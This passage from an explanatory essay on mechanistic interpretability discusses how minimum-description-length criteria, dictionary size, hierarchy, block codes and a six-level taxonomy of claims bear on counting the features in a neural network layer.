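That code wastes bits because it ignores that every picture has exactly one colour and one shape. Sending one of three colours and then one of three shapes takes only 2 × log₂ 3, or 3.17 bits. Sending one of the nine combinations also takes 3.17 bits, so the two dictionaries tie.

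Counting the bits needed to store the dictionary could break the tie. In a layer of 768 dimensions, with 7 bits per number, three extra directions take 16,128 bits. The six simple latents would then give the shorter description under the second code. Under the first code, the composed latents save 0.98 bits per picture, so they make up for the extra storage after about 16,450 pictures. The criterion would give six features on a smaller sample and nine on a larger one. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave dictionary storage out of the formula because it becomes negligible with enough data. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) includes it, with separate penalties for the remaining error, the active entries and using a dictionary entry at all.

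A code can also take advantage of hierarchy. Suppose 30% of texts mention an animal and half of those mention a bird. An ordinary SAE could have one latent for birds and another for all other animals, which would take 1.22 bits per text to encode. If we send "animal" first and add "bird" only when "animal" is on, we need only 1.18 bits. Both codes use two latents, but in the second "animal" also fires on birds, which avoids the gap that absorption creates.

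Other codes change the kind of unit we count. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes activations with blocks of several dimensions instead of single directions. On the image model DINOv3, block codes took fewer bits than an ordinary SAE at the same distortion, for every dictionary width and sparsity tested. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest description, and the best block size fell as the dictionary got wider. A plane, which takes at least two directions to describe, can therefore count as one unit if we allow blocks.

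Researchers must also choose an error tolerance and a precision for the activations. A stricter tolerance can justify latents for details that would count as error under a looser one. Researchers can measure the error as the distance between activation vectors or as the change in the model's predictions.

Choosing what to describe is harder. SAEs give a short description of the activations, and VPD gives a short description of the parameters the network needs on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the goal is a short description of the computation, and that a short list of parameters is only a proxy. Until researchers agree on how to measure the description length of a computation, MDL can rank dictionaries under a given code, but it can't establish that the top-ranked one contains the network's own units.

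### How researchers proceed without an answer

In practice, researchers choose a dictionary to suit the task. Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several widths, though they have no method for predicting which will work best. A smaller dictionary worked better for changing the model's answer about first letters, but finding a rare subject such as a London borough takes a very large one.

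*Med-SegLens* (2026), a typical example, applies SAEs to models that mark out regions in medical images, with dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times the size of the layer. The smallest dictionaries had broad latents that were hard to interpret, while the largest had more splitting and many more dead latents. The researchers chose 16 times as the best balance between reconstruction, live latents and interpretability. This is a reasonable way to choose a tool, but it doesn't estimate how many features the model has.

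Dictionary size also affects statistics that seem to be about the model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the network's weights to test whether individual latents have specialised computational roles. A smaller share of latents passed in Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2 9B, but the Llama SAE had twice as many latents (32,768 versus 16,384). If each SAE had 1,000 specialised latents, the shares would be 3.1% for Llama and 6.1% for Gemma.

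Splitting may also have lowered the scores. Suppose an attention head reads the direction for a broad feature, and an SAE has split that feature into narrower latents. If one of these latents has a cosine of 0.6 with the broad direction and the head doesn't read the rest of the latent's direction, the latent scores only 60% of what a single broad latent would. Each narrower latent could therefore fail the test even though the broad feature would pass.

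This is a reason to group latents in circuit diagrams, which show how latents in one layer influence later ones. Researchers often draw several latents with similar meanings and connections as a single node, usually choosing the groups by hand. The three base64 latents could be one node in a diagram of how a model continues a base64 string. They would have to be separate in a diagram of why the model rarely predicts a digit after a single-digit token, because only the digit latent has this effect.

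Grouping several features into one node is a hypothesis that they do the same job in the behaviour under study. Researchers can test it by ablating the features one at a time on the same inputs, though other parts of the network may compensate and hide the effect. The number of nodes still depends partly on presentation, since two careful researchers could group the same circuit differently.

### Six levels of claim

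Much of the disagreement about counting comes from conflating different claims about features. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim. They apply these levels to individual features, but the levels also help clarify what a total would mean.

| Level | Claim | What a count would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the activations | Little, because the list of properties has no natural end |
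| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder recovers the feature's value within a set tolerance | The number of readable features on a list chosen beforehand |
| 3. Identification | A method recovers the feature's direction, apart from order, sign and scale | The number of directions in the layer, if the method finds them all |
| 4. Functional substitution | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activations | The size of one working substitute |
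| 5. Causal deployment | An intervention changes behaviour through the claimed pathway | The number of distinct effects found with the chosen interventions |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts results that it was not fitted to | The number of variables in a tested explanation |

At level 2, a count is meaningful only once we fix the decoder, the tolerance and the data. Shi and colleagues give the example of a layer with one neuron and two features. The neuron is 1 when only the first feature is present, −1 when only the second is, and 0 otherwise. If each feature is independently present on 1% of inputs, a decoder with a ReLU explains 99% of the variance of each feature, erring only when both are present. The best linear decoder explains 50%. If we require 95%, the neuron has two readable features with the ReLU decoder and none with the linear one. If we require 99.5%,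 it has none with either.

The question "how many features does this layer have?" has its most literal meaning at Level 3. Toy networks can meet this standard, as when SPD recovered the five directions of the pentagon. For trained language models, SAEs from different seeds disagree, which is strong evidence that current methods have not met it. There may be nothing to identify at this level if the layer isn't a sum of a definite set of directions.

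Success at level 4 doesn't settle the count, because the six simple latents and the nine composed ones both reproduce the activations exactly. Level 5 better separates directions with different effects, but the total still depends on which interventions and inputs are used. The directions that pass may not fit into a single dictionary either, as with the animals and attributes.

Level 6 can favour one count over another when rival explanations make different predictions. In the eggs and cubes case, researchers could fit both the two-property and the four-type explanation to three types of object, then show the model the fourth. Only the two-property explanation predicts the layer's activation vector for the fourth type. If that prediction is right, and editing colour alone changes the answer as expected, there is good reason to say this layer uses two main variables for this task.
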